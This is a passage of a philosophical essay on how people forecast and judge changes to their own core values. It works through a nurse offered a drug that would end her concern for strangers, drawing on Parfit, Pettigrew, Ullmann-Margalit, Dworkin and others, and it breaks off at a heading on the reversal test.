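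Some of the change that people seem not to predict may be noise in their ratings. A student whose values haven't changed might rate tradition 6 in December and 7 the following December, and so appear to have changed by a point. Her present and predicted ratings, however, come from a single sitting and vary together. One measure in the study, a ten-item personality questionnaire, did not show the general pattern. People's answers to it agreed closely when they repeated it after two weeks (a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a shorter questionnaire), so this exception is what we would expect if unreliable answers had inflated the apparent change elsewhere. The same worry applies to the life satisfaction survey, which used a single question.

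Participants most often failed to foresee getting worse. On the shorter personality measure, those whose scores fell over the year lost an average of 12.25 points out of 100, after predicting a gain of 3.62. Those whose scores rose gained 13.07, after predicting 7.73. For values, the researchers treated a drop in importance as a decline, because people in a separate sample said they would be displeased to see such a drop for nearly all of the ten values. Here too, people who declined made larger errors than people who improved.

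This suggests that someone like the nurse would be unlikely to predict on her own that she would gradually stop caring about strangers. Nurses who become hardened over a career probably didn't expect to. But the doctor has told her which concern the drug would remove, so she can't make that mistake about the drug. She is more likely to misjudge how she would feel about her life once she stopped caring. The man considering the Army Reserves is at risk of making both mistakes.

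Jarrett also wondered whether people would underestimate change in others. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly all of 20 other things, including health and income. In eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as the other things or more. So vanity isn't the only reason people underestimate changes in their own personalities. Another may be that they think of anyone's personality as fixed. Wright and colleagues didn't ask about values, so we don't know whether people think of those as fixed too.

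### How patients and healthy people rate the same illness

The health research is closer to the nurse's predicament because it compares people who imagine having a condition with people who have it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Sackett and Torrance that used a scale on which 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who weren't patients predicted that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives 0.56. Boyd and colleagues found the same pattern for colostomies.

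Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel followed the same people for a year, which avoided the problem that people who end up on dialysis may have been more cheerful to begin with. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life with a new kidney and without one. A year later, those who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who hadn't reported a higher one. Both groups had expected the kidney to make more difference than it did.

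A woman on dialysis might rate her life 0.56. One explanation is that she has adapted to the needles and the sessions have become routine. Adaptation alone explains only why her rating is high. For it to explain why healthy people predict lower ratings, they must also fail to foresee it, perhaps because they are picturing her first week. The formula for projection bias describes this kind of mistaken forecast.

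But she may also have changed the standard by which she judges her life, which quality-of-life researchers call response shift. She might use the numbers differently, rating a week she once called poor as good because she now compares herself with other patients. In that case, healthy people could predict every detail of her week correctly and still get her rating wrong. Or she might have stopped caring about the choir and started caring a great deal about her garden. This would be a change in her values, and 0.39 and 0.56 would then differ for the same reason as the nurse's 20 and 90.

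Loewenstein and colleagues mention work by Baron and others in which more precise scales widened the gap between patients' ratings and everyone else's. If patients were only using the numbers differently, the gap should have narrowed. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson found direct evidence of mistaken forecasts, since getting healthy people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brought their predictions closer to what patients say. The snack experiment also supports mistaken forecasts as the explanation, because people choosing a chocolate bar aren't using a rating scale.

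Healthy people do seem to make a real error, but it may not account for the whole gap. The transplant study can't rule out a change of values, because a single overall rating doesn't show what a patient has come to care about. A patient who dreaded another year of dialysis might have discovered gardening in the meantime. In that case, only part of the gap would be a mistake for the nurse to correct. A healthy man who lives for his choir may understand the teacher's life perfectly well and still rate it at 0.39 by his own values.

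### How much of this applies to core values

The experiments on appetite give some reason to expect a larger error when a core value changes. People have been hungry and then eaten all their lives, and their present hunger still influences which snack they choose for next week. But the nurse has never experienced lasting indifference to the patients in front of her. However, Mathony and Messerli's meta-analysis suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not necessarily make her forecast worse.

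We can't assume that the 0.4 from the snack experiment applies to her. Loewenstein and colleagues say that a single α is too restrictive as a general definition, because it implies that a person who isn't thirsty and has never used cocaine would be equally bad at predicting how she would feel when thirsty and when addicted. Noise may also be an exception to the rule that people predict the direction of a change correctly. They expect to get used to noise, but they tend to find it more and more irritating.

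The office workers also had no reason to resist imagining themselves full after lunch. The nurse, however, may be reluctant to imagine herself content beside a groaning man, as some readers are reluctant to imagine immoral worlds. This reluctance might push her forecast of her later satisfaction further below 90 than ordinary projection bias would.

A more important difference is that correcting the error may not settle whether to change a core value. Most people would agree that the person who eats the snack should decide whether it was the right one, so someone who learns that he will be full after lunch on Thursday has a good reason to order the apple. With a core value, people disagree about which self's preferences should count, and even an accurate forecast would not show whether it is a mistake to judge the change by present values. Better forecasting could settle the matter for a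 nurse who wanted only to be satisfied later, because it would raise her estimate from 62 to 90. The actual nurse would learn only that she would be happier on the drug than she had thought.

The evidence about values is more limited than the evidence about snacks. Quoidbach et al. and Molouki et al. both asked people to rate abstractions such as security and tradition, and to predict how their values would change. A student who comes to value tradition slightly less during a year at college has not gone through a change like the one the drug causes. Neither team described a particular change and asked people how life would seem after it, which is what the nurse has to work out.

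### Correcting the forecast

In principle, someone who knows the size of her own bias can undo it. The formula can be rearranged:

True later utility = (predicted utility − α × present utility) ÷ (1 − α)

With the nurse's figures, this gives (62 − 0.4 × 20) ÷ 0.6 = 90. But she doesn't know α. If it were 0.2, she would have predicted 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76, and correcting this as though α were 0.4 would give (76 − 8) ÷ 0.6, or about 113. That overestimates her later contentment by 23 points, whereas her uncorrected prediction was 14 points too low.

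Psychologists have tried simpler remedies with healthy people who were predicting patients' quality of life. One theory was that healthy people exaggerate the effect of an illness because they are thinking about nothing else, so Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried a wide range of exercises meant to draw their attention away from it. These pushed the predictions even further below what patients report. Asking people to think about adaptation sometimes improved their predictions.

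No one in these studies was predicting a change in core values, but the nurse could try the same exercise. She could list things that used to trouble her at work and ask herself how soon she stopped noticing them. For example, the smell of the ward kept her from eating lunch in her first month, but now she remembers it only when a visitor opens a window.

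## Which values should judge a change of values

Suppose the nurse's forecast is now perfect. She knows how long the man in the end bed would wait, how well she would sleep, and that she would rate her life on the drug at 90. She still has to decide whether to go by that 90 or by the 20 she gives the drug today.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century with a similar problem. In several years he will inherit vast estates, and because he is a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants. He suspects that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them and asks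 her to revoke the document.

Most people think that whoever receives a promise can cancel it. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes may be an exception, because craving clouds his judgement when he begs for one, but nothing clouds the landowner's judgement. A general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order can still call the attack off, and it seems that the landowner can likewise release his wife from her promise. Parfit thinks she can consistently disagree only if she believes she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. He finds that belief natural, though he admits that people could abuse it, for example by blaming a past self for a bank robbery they committed that morning.

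The Russian expects his ideals to fade whatever he does, so he can protect only the land, whereas the nurse can prevent the change itself by saying no. But both are using their current values to decide about a future in which they may not hold them.

### Serving values one now rejects

Thomas Nagel had raised the same difficulty about a young man who lives for sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel thought the man could respond in two ways. He could ignore his future values because he is strongly convinced that they are worthless. Or he could treat both sets of values as preferences, and follow the principle that people should live in whatever style they choose. In that case he ought to take some care not to ruin his chances of becoming respectable.

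Parfit uses the young man as a counterexample to the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all his present and future desires. Under that theory, the young man shouldn't sign a petition that would embarrass his conservative middle-aged self unless the benefits outweigh the harms when he counts both selves impartially. He may discount his later values because he might never come to hold them, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks this restriction is indefensible if some values are better justified than others. A man can sincerely say that something is true although he used to doubt it or will one day doubt it, but not that it is true although he doesn't believe it now. Similarly, Parfit argues, he can't give what he now thinks worthless the same weight as what he now thinks worthwhile.

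If the young man replies that people grow wiser, Parfit's answer is that someone who can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement has in effect already changed his mind. The same goes for the nurse, because the doctor has told her exactly what the change would be. If she thought the drug would cure her of an exaggerated idea of how much strangers' pain matters, she would already think the idea exaggerated, and she wouldn't rate the drug as low as 20. A student starting a philosophy degree is different because she may expect to hold better views in three years without knowing which, so she has some reason to avoid commitments that would be hard to undo.

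Another worry is that it is arrogant to assume that one's present values are the right ones. Parfit takes this seriously, but he points out that it doesn't support being fair only to one's own past and future selves. If the young man shouldn't favour his values because they are current, he shouldn't favour them because they are his either, and he ought to give equal weight to everyone who is as likely to be right as he is. The nurse would then have to consult the ward sister and the man in the end bed as well as her later self.

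Parfit's argument covers only desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. From age seven to twenty-four he wanted above all to be a poet, and he lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. The drug might work like that. The nurse could still agree that the man's pain was bad, as one might agree about a famine two centuries ago, and not get up to help him. But she is deciding before she takes the drug, when her concern does rest on the judgement that his pain matters, and she has no comparable reason to want to lose that concern.

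### Three rules for the nurse

She could follow any of three rules. The first, the present-values rule, is to judge both options by the values she has now. The second is to judge each outcome by the values she would hold in it. The third is to combine the two sets of values in a weighted sum, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on her present values and 1 − w on the later ones.

| Rule | Taking the drug | Refusing it | Verdict |
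|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | 20 | 80 | Refuse |
| Values held in each outcome | 90 | 80 | Take it |
| Weighted sum | 20w + 90(1 − w) | 80 | Take it only if w is below 1/7 |

Refusing scores 80 at every weighting because it leaves her values as they are. The drug's weighted sum is 90 − 70w, which is 55 at equal weights. It exceeds 80 only when w is less than 1/7, which means counting her later values more than six times as heavily as her present ones.

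One-seventh was also the amount of projection bias that would reverse the choice of someone who cared only about later satisfaction. That person would mix the two ratings by mistake, whereas here she would know both ratings and mix them on purpose.

The present-values rule looks foolish in some cases. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog gives the example of a one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid when the buyer turns 80. A buyer who loves Disney World now and considers only his present values will pay a good deal for the pass, even though he can expect to care very little for Disney World by then.

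I think a defender of the rule can explain this. The buyer wants to enjoy himself at Disney World, and he can predict that at 80 he won't. Parfit calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. The nurse's concern is not conditional in this way, because she wants somebody to help the man even on nights when she doesn't care. The Russian would want the same for the peasants. So a person who judges by present values can defer to her later tastes without deferring to her later ideals.

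For the same reason, her present rating may already include some concern for how she will feel. The 20 would presumably be lower if she weren't going to be content on the drug, so adding part of the 90 may count her contentment twice. Yoaav Isaacs says that an agent should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs and current utilities, even when that means preventing her future self from getting what she wants. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on liking things as they are, though some people suspect that this position is mere attachment to the status quo.

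Judging each outcome from within has a different weakness, because it favours whichever self is easiest to please. Suppose the doctor has a second drug that would leave the nurse interested only in folding towels, and that she would then rate her life 95. By this rule she should prefer that life both to her present one and to life on the first drug. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) discusses this problem for the view that the best choice for someone is the future with the most welfare in it, where her welfare at any time depends on what she and the world are like then. Some radical changes seem good for the person who undergoes them, but many don't, and the difference is hard to explain on this view.

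### The life one actually leads

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends the rule more carefully. He considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. He argues that what is prudent depends on how she feels about a life when she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant.

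Suppose that if she marries, she will rate her marriage 40 and the single life 60, and that if she stays single, she will rate the single life 50 and marriage 70. She will envy the other life equally in either case. Bykvist's principle compares only the 40 and the 50, because the 60 and the 70 are ratings of a life she wouldn't be leading. By this principle, she should stay single, even though she will envy her married friends.

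The same figures illustrate a problem Bykvist describes in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. If preferences determine what is better for her, then once she is single, marriage would be better for her, because she prefers it. If the strength of her desires determines how good each life is, the single life is better, because 50 is more than 40. He warns that anyone who accepts both ideas risks incoherence.

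Whether these absent selves count makes a large difference to the nurse. Her later self might rate the years of jumping up at every groan at 30. If the later values applied to both options, refusing would score 80w + 30(1 − w), and the drug would score higher whenever w was below one-half rather than one-seventh. On Bykvist's principle, that 30 shouldn't count, because if she refuses the drug, she never becomes the person who would give that rating.

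But Bykvist is asking what is prudent, meaning best for the chooser herself. The nurse might accept that the drug would be best for her and still refuse it, as she might turn down a better-paid job because her ward is short of staff. Her present rating of 20 is mostly about the patients. If she compares it with the 90 as though it rated her own welfare, she leaves the patients out of her decision.

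R. A. Briggs proposes an alternative that also appeals to prudence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs puts the preferences a person actually has ahead of those she would have had, but does not put present preferences ahead of future ones. This view suits people whose values will change whatever they do. Nagel's young man will want tranquillity, and because that future desire is an actual one, he has some reason to provide for it.

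The nurse's choice, however, determines which preferences will be actual. Suppose we apply the idea in the simplest way. If she refuses, all her actual preferences, present and future, favour refusing. If she takes the drug, she prefers refusing only until she swallows it, and for the next forty years she prefers having taken it. Most of her actual preferences will support whichever choice she makes, so they give her little help in deciding, though their support may comfort her afterwards.

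### Choosing on behalf of all one's selves

Richard Pettigrew worked out the most developed version of the weighted sum after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He summarises it in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He treats a person as a collective of selves with different values, in which the current self makes the decisions until the next one takes over. Because its decisions affect later selves, the current self has something like a moral duty to take their values into account, though it may give its own a bit more weight. It may also owe something to past selves, if they made sacrifices that put it where it is.

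The nurse could fill this in as follows. At nineteen she worked nights in a care home to pay for her training, and that self would have rated the drug 10 and refusing it 90. Suppose she gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.5 and her later self 0.4:

Taking the drug: 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 47

Refusing it: 0.1 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 80 = 81

Because the nurse may not know her later values, Pettigrew gives each of her possible future utilities a probability, using testimony and statistics about people like her. If she thought there was a 70 per cent chance she would rate life on the drug 90 and a 30 per cent chance she would rate it only 50, she would use the average, 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78. This is less than the 80 she gets from refusing, so she should refuse however little weight she gives her present values.

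Past selves are the most surprising members of the collective. Parfit imagines spending fifty years wanting above all to save Venice, paying regularly into a fund, and then losing interest because of some new passion. If desires count equally whenever he has them, and count for more the longer they last, he may have to go on paying for the few years he has left, although he doesn't want to and never will again. Parfit thinks this conclusion may embarrass anyone who favours equal treatment for all times. Pettigrew can avoid the worst of this problem because he bases the claims of past selves on what they gave up. The nurse's nineteen-year-old self has a claim because she gave up her nights, but a past self who only had strong opinions may have none.

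He thinks a self should count for more the more closely it is connected to the present one through shared memories, beliefs and values, though he leaves the exact weights partly open. He gives the example of a student who despises people who care about money, yet chooses business over art because he expects to care about money later. Such a student will feel alienated from his own decision. The nurse's self on the drug would have all her present memories and almost all her present values, but would lack the value she least wants to lose. It is hard to say how closely connected the two selves would be.

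Even so, on the original figures the drug wins only if the weights are very lopsided, so Pettigrew's rule normally agrees with the present-values rule. But the agreement depends on those figures. Suppose another drug made her so enthusiastic about indifference that her later self would rate the result 300. The sum would then be 300 − 280w, which exceeds 80 whenever w is below about 0.79. The rule would therefore require her to take the drug even if she gave three-quarters of the weight to her present values and now found the whole prospect appalling.

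### Whether the sums make sense

Whether that 300 is cheating depends on what the numbers measure. Decision theorists usually derive them from gambles, using a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the best outcome the nurse is considering is set at 100 and the worst at 0, a rating of 20 for the drug means that she would be indifferent between taking it for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best outcome and an 80 per cent chance of the worst.

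Her later self could answer the same kind of question and arrive at 90. But the later self's worst outcome might be a month of broken sleep, while the present nurse's is a ward full of people whom nobody helps, and the method doesn't show that these are equally bad. Isaacs objects to Pettigrew on this ground, because averaging two people's utilities requires more information than their gambles provide. Without a common scale, the weighted sum is meaningless, and so is the comparison of 90 with 80 that favored taking the drug. The present-values rule doesn't need a common scale, because both its numbers come from the same person on the same day.

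Pettigrew proposes scaling the utility functions to each other by matching intervals. The drug leaves the nurse's love for her sister alone, for example, so she could assume that the difference between seeing her sister on Sunday and missing her is worth the same before and after, and measure everything else against it. But she might become fonder of her sister once strangers stopped competing for her attention, and she would need some other fixed point to detect that change. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that it is hard to interpret how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, a difficulty that resembles the one with dialysis patients.

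Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, finds a further problem with using gambles. The method assumes that a chance of something is valuable only because of the thing itself. But danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile for mountaineers, so a safe climb would be a different experience. Randell thinks some transformative choices are similar. A new teacher among jaded colleagues risks coming to care more about fitting in than about teaching. If she keeps caring about her pupils, part of her pride comes from having run that risk. Gambles over guaranteed outcomes would then give the wrong measure of what teaching is worth to her.

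This seems right about the teacher, and it would also apply to a nurse who spends thirty years on a busy ward without becoming callous. It applies less to the drug, because the drug is certain to remove concern, and nobody takes pride in having risked a change that was bound to happen.

Paul objects to the picture of a collective because it treats a person's future selves as third parties. She says the problem in a transformative choice is how to integrate oneself with the person one will become. A woman deciding whether to have a child wants to know whether she can see the mother's life as hers, and a fair settlement between her and a mother regarded as someone else wouldn't tell her that.

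Pettigrew might answer that talk of selves needn't assume much metaphysics. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, an essay on well-being and changing attitudes, uses "selves" only as a convenient way to distinguish the versions of a person who hold different attitudes at different times. That would be enough to write down the sums. But Pettigrew also needs a reason for the current self to care about the sums, and the reason he gives is something like a moral duty to the other selves, which makes them sound like other people.

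If future selves are like other people, the duty to them is weaker in the nurse's case than his argument requires. When a woman saves for retirement, her older self will exist whether she saves or not, and will be poor if she doesn't. The contented, indifferent nurse will exist only if the present nurse takes the drug. If she refuses it, no future self will miss being indifferent. Taking it because the resulting self would be pleased with her life is more like having a child because the child would be happy, and few people think they are obliged to do that.

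### Decisions that may be too big

These difficulties might suggest that no rule could be right. Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting* that ordinary decision theory works for middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects. It can't determine which of several identical sweets to take from a bowl, because there is no reason to prefer one. She thinks it also fails for the largest personal decisions, which she calls cases of opting. Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne and people defecting from the Eastern bloc.

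A person who opts makes a choice that she knows is likely to transform her central beliefs and desires and that she knows she can't undo. She continues to measure her life against the option she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting from converting, in which the person feels she has no alternative, and from drifting, in which she takes a series of small steps and sees only afterwards where they led.

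Ullmann-Margalit starts from the usual account of a rational act as the best way to satisfy a person's desires, given that person's beliefs, so those beliefs and desires are the basis for judging whether the person acts rationally. Someone who opts exchanges one set of beliefs and desires for another. Beforehand, they can reason only from the first set, and they can't know what the second will be like. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the ordinary notion of rational choice doesn't cover opting. She doesn't call people who opt irrational, since that would imply that they had a rational way of choosing and failed to use it. They may still choose reasonably, or at least sanely.

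The argument relies partly on ignorance, which a perfect forecast removes by telling the nurse what her new desires would be. She must still reason from her present desires, a constraint that Ullmann-Margalit compares to a prison. But people make every decision from their present desires, even the decision to buy milk, and it seems odd to say that the nurse cannot rationally refuse something that she rates at 20 and fully understands. She still lacks a verdict that her later self would also have to accept.

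Ullmann-Margalit returned to that point in a note in *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay. The note describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. She asks whether he chose rightly, and then who is asking, who is answering, and on whose behalf. She suspects that the answer depends on second-order preferences, or preferences about what preferences to have. The man had preferred not to acquire a father's preferences, but once he had them, he approved of having them. His old and new selves therefore disagreed about second-order preferences too. Likewise, the nurse wants to go on caring, but on the drug she would be glad not to care.

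Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent chair. The nurse could ask for a dose that wears off after a week. But if the doctor asked her on the fifth day, while it was still working, whether she wanted to continue, she would probably say yes. For the trial to inform her present self, she would have to decide on the eighth day, after it had worn off and she could hear the man again. Raising the dose a little each month would be worse, because a slightly less concerned nurse would decide on each increase, and she might end up at a dose she would never have accepted at once.

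### Margo's directive

Advance directives raise the same problem in hospitals. In these documents, people say how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide. The best-known example concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described her in 1991. She said she enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

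Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), asks us to suppose that Margo, who has dementia, had signed a directive while she was still competent, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He argues that her doctors should in principle respect it if she now caught pneumonia. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a sandwich or a tune, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has an experiential interest in staying alive. But only the earlier Margo could form a view about how her life should go, and Dworkin thinks that view still governs because she hasn't replaced it with another.

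The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that they lose the chance to change their minds. She also doubted that everyone cares as much about the shape of their whole life as Dworkin supposes, since many people live day to day. In her view, doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and would lose it if they followed the directive.

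Dresser's point about ignorance is a good one in practice, because healthy people greatly underrate the lives of patients. But even if the earlier Margo had predicted everything correctly, including her happiness, the dispute over whose values should count would remain. The doctors should let her die if they go by her values when she signed, and give her the antibiotics if they go by how her life is for her now. A weighted sum could favor either choice. If it weighted each view by the years she held it, as in the case of Venice, the earlier Margo's seventy years would easily outweigh the later Margo's five.

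But the directive differs from the nurse's refusal. When the nurse refuses, her contented later self never exists and so loses nothing. Margo's later self already exists when the doctors open the file, and following the directive would kill her. The argument that someone must act on the values she now accepts was also addressed to the person acting. It applies to the earlier Margo's choice of what to write, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor at the bedside should take "now" to mean the day she signed or the day the doctor must decide.

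Dworkin's argument wouldn't cover the nurse either, if she ended up on the drug after signing a document asking her colleagues to stop her. She could still form a view about her life as a whole, and it would be the opposite of the one she had signed. Her colleagues would then face the same choice as the Russian landowner's wife. Even some dementia patients may be closer to the landowner than to Dworkin's Margo. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not merely enjoy them, long after they lose the ability to plan their lives.

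### A patient with a switch

In a case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported in a Dutch medical journal in 2004, doctors could consult a patient both when he was manic and when he was not. The patient, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease, had electrodes in his brain that stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in controlling movement. The stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic. He had grandiose ideas, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and mood stabilisers didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator to stop the mania, the disease left him bedridden.

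So he could live in a nursing home, clear-minded but hardly able to move, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. His doctors judged him competent when the stimulation was off, and they asked him to choose then. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric hospital.

The present-values rule handles this case fairly easily, though people sometimes present it as a conflict between two selves. The man chose for himself while his mind was clear, he had already experienced the other condition, and he thought being able to move was worth the mania. With the stimulator on, he would probably have agreed, in which case the other two rules give the same answer. His core values may not have differed much between the two states. Mania distorts judgement and mood, and a man can run up debts while still caring about staying solvent.

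The case would have been much harder if he had wanted the stimulator left on whenever it was on and left off whenever it was off. Each preference would have been his present one when he expressed it, so his doctors could have obtained either answer by choosing when to ask. Whichever state came first, they could still have had a good reason to ask with the stimulator off, because mania impairs a person's ability to weigh the consequences of a decision.

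A similar reason would be harder to find for the nurse. Suppose she took the drug once a week and gave one answer on the fifth day and the opposite answer on the eighth. On the fifth day she could add up the consequences as well as ever and tell the doctor exactly how long the man in the end bed had been waiting.

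## Whether judging by present values is a bias

Suppose that on the eighth day the doctor showed the nurse the answer she had given on the fifth. She would probably dismiss it as a bias caused by the drug, though on the fifth day she could have dismissed her original refusal as a bias caused by her upbringing.

A bias is a systematic departure from a standard. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilos is biased because a person's weight doesn't depend on what the scale shows. Projection bias also has a standard, since a person's later ratings show how far off her predictions were. But when the nurse rates the drug at 20, there is no equally obvious standard for her rating. Anyone who calls it biased has to explain what the right rating would depend on.

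### Why approving of one's own values proves little

The argument that the nurse is biased starts from the fact that almost everyone who judges their own values by those same values will approve of them. She wants to go on caring about strangers because they would suffer if she stopped. If she lived for folding towels, she would want to keep that value because without it she would fold fewer towels.

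The nurse's approval of her own values is only weak evidence that they are good. Suppose that 95 per cent of people with good values approve of their own values, and so do 90 per cent of people with bad ones. If she at first thinks her values are equally likely to be good or bad and then notices that she approves of them, her confidence that they are good should rise to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. Disapproval would be stronger evidence. If she wished she had other values, like Bob with his jelly doughnuts, her confidence should drop to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or about 33 per cent.

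The way people acquire their values makes the charge more serious. In *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people hastily pick up what is in their heads from parents, films and whatever else is around, so they should be ready to doubt nearly all of it, including their values. The nurse may owe her concern to the nights she worked in a care home at nineteen. If she had worked at a bank that year instead, she might now care about different things.

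But the same charge applies to the 90, since the nurse's later self would be approving of values she got from a tablet. If approving of one's own values counts for almost nothing, she should be less confident in refusing the drug, but this gives her no reason to take it.

### What the right answer could depend on

Moral realists hold that some things matter whatever anyone thinks about them. On this view, everyone has to judge by their present values, but some people do it badly, and the nurse's values can be biased just as a scale can. If strangers' pain matters as much as she thinks it does, her 20 may be about right, and the drug would make her judgement worse. If she has always exaggerated its importance, her rating of the drug is too low. She can check her values only against arguments and other people's opinions, and she has to use her own judgement to decide which of those to believe.

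Someone who thinks that values rest on a person's own attitudes has less reason to call judging by present values a bias. If what matters for the nurse depends on what she cares about, then her present values are the standard, and she can't depart from it by using them. The indifferent nurse would want different things, but she wouldn't be biased either.

This excuses both of them too easily, because people seem to make mistakes about what to value, not only about how to get it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realised she was trying to impress her friend Beatrice. In another of his examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and he would give it away if he pictured those lives more vividly.

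Cases like these lead many philosophers to appeal to idealised attitudes. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of improvement, such as learning all the facts, imagining them vividly and sorting out her inconsistencies. The nurse would be biased if her present values differed systematically from those she would reach through this process. The view looks promising because an idealised version of the nurse would judge between the 20 and the 90, rather than the nurse as she is or the nurse on the drug.

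Carlsmith had long treated the idealised view as his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard. The view demands full information, and a mind that knew everything relevant would be nothing like a well-read human, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. It can't explain the appeal beyond saying it's a bit like happiness, and it thinks the machines probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create either this world or a field of happy puppies, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something wonderful that he would also want if he understood it, or has turned into an alien.

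He also describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If the ideal process includes reading the novel, she ought to be an egoist, and if it doesn't, somebody has already decided that the novel corrupts people rather than enlightening them. The nurse's drug raises the same question. Full information might seem to include knowing what indifference is like, in which case the nurse's ideal adviser would have to take the drug and might then recommend it.

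She could choose the ideal process by asking which one she now trusts. But her opinions about how to reflect came from the same hasty upbringing as her other values, so it is odd to treat only those opinions as infallible. Or she could choose the process that her ideal self would choose. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Many processes would pass this test, including brainwashing, because anyone who can brainwash a person into wanting paperclips can also brainwash her into believing that the change showed her the truth.

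Perhaps the processes would mostly lead to the same values. Carlsmith thinks that few plausible versions of himself would want to spend their lives eating bricks, even if they disagreed about mirrors. The nurse could likewise imagine many better-informed versions of herself, some who had read more philosophy and some who had spent a month as patients on her own ward. If nearly all of them still cared about strangers, that would be better evidence for her values than her approval of them today. She would still have to leave out the versions who had learned about indifference by becoming indifferent, and Carlsmith thinks that whether to leave them out is something she has to choose and can't discover.

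### Doubting one value with the help of others

The usual reply to the charge of bias is that every evaluation has to start from some values. Callard makes this reply to Hanson when he suggests that people could test their values for consistency. She points out that they would first have to value consistency. She loves buying dresses and also wants room to move about in her bedroom, so she can ask whether the dresses are getting in the way. But that doesn't settle whether she should give up the dresses or the space, and if she appeals to a higher value to decide, she isn't questioning that value.

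Hanson answers that the same is true of beliefs. A person has to rely on some beliefs to doubt another, and nobody concludes from this that beliefs are beyond criticism. Callard thinks the two cases aren't quite parallel, because Descartes at least claimed to have found a belief that nobody could doubt and to have rebuilt the rest on it, and no one makes such a claim about desires. But Hanson's argument works without such a foundation, as long as a person can hold enough fixed to test one value at a time.

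The nurse can judge one of her present values by the many others she holds. Suppose she learns from the charts that she gets up faster for elderly men, and realises that they remind her of her father. She also believes that patients have an equal claim on her, and by that standard her concern is biased in the ordinary sense. She could examine her concern for strangers as a whole in the same way, by asking whether it makes her neglect her sister or patronise patients who would rather manage for themselves. She might find that it does, a little. But it is hard to see which of her other values would then give her a reason to have no concern for strangers at all.

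Callard has another reason for thinking that people can't straightforwardly doubt their values. On her account, to value something is to be disposed to believe that it is valuable, to want to do something about it, and to have feelings about it, such as grief when it is lost. Doubting means asking whether something is true, so only the belief can be doubted. The drug might leave the nurse's belief about the man's pain as it was and remove only her desires and feelings about it. So even if she had excellent grounds for doubting that his pain mattered, the drug wouldn't be a way of acting on that doubt.

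Callard thinks people improve their values mainly by coming to appreciate something more fully, after which other things matter less to them. She used to love books as objects and collected them. Later she realised that what she loved was the ideas in them, and now she throws a book out after reading it and buys another copy if she needs one. Hanson's account of his own change is more mixed. He stopped pursuing the usual marks of status partly because he found other things he cared about more, but also because he met people who had them and saw how little they were getting for their effort.

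The second half of his story counts against Callard's general claim, since seeing through something is also a way to change one's mind about it. She is more persuasive when she says that making one's values consistent produces rather shallow changes. A person eventually reaches the things she cares about most, and is unwilling to give them up for the sake of consistency. The nurse can use local doubt to correct her favouritism towards elderly men, but she probably can't use it, or anything else Hanson proposes, to find out whether everything she holds dear is a mistake.

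### The reversal test

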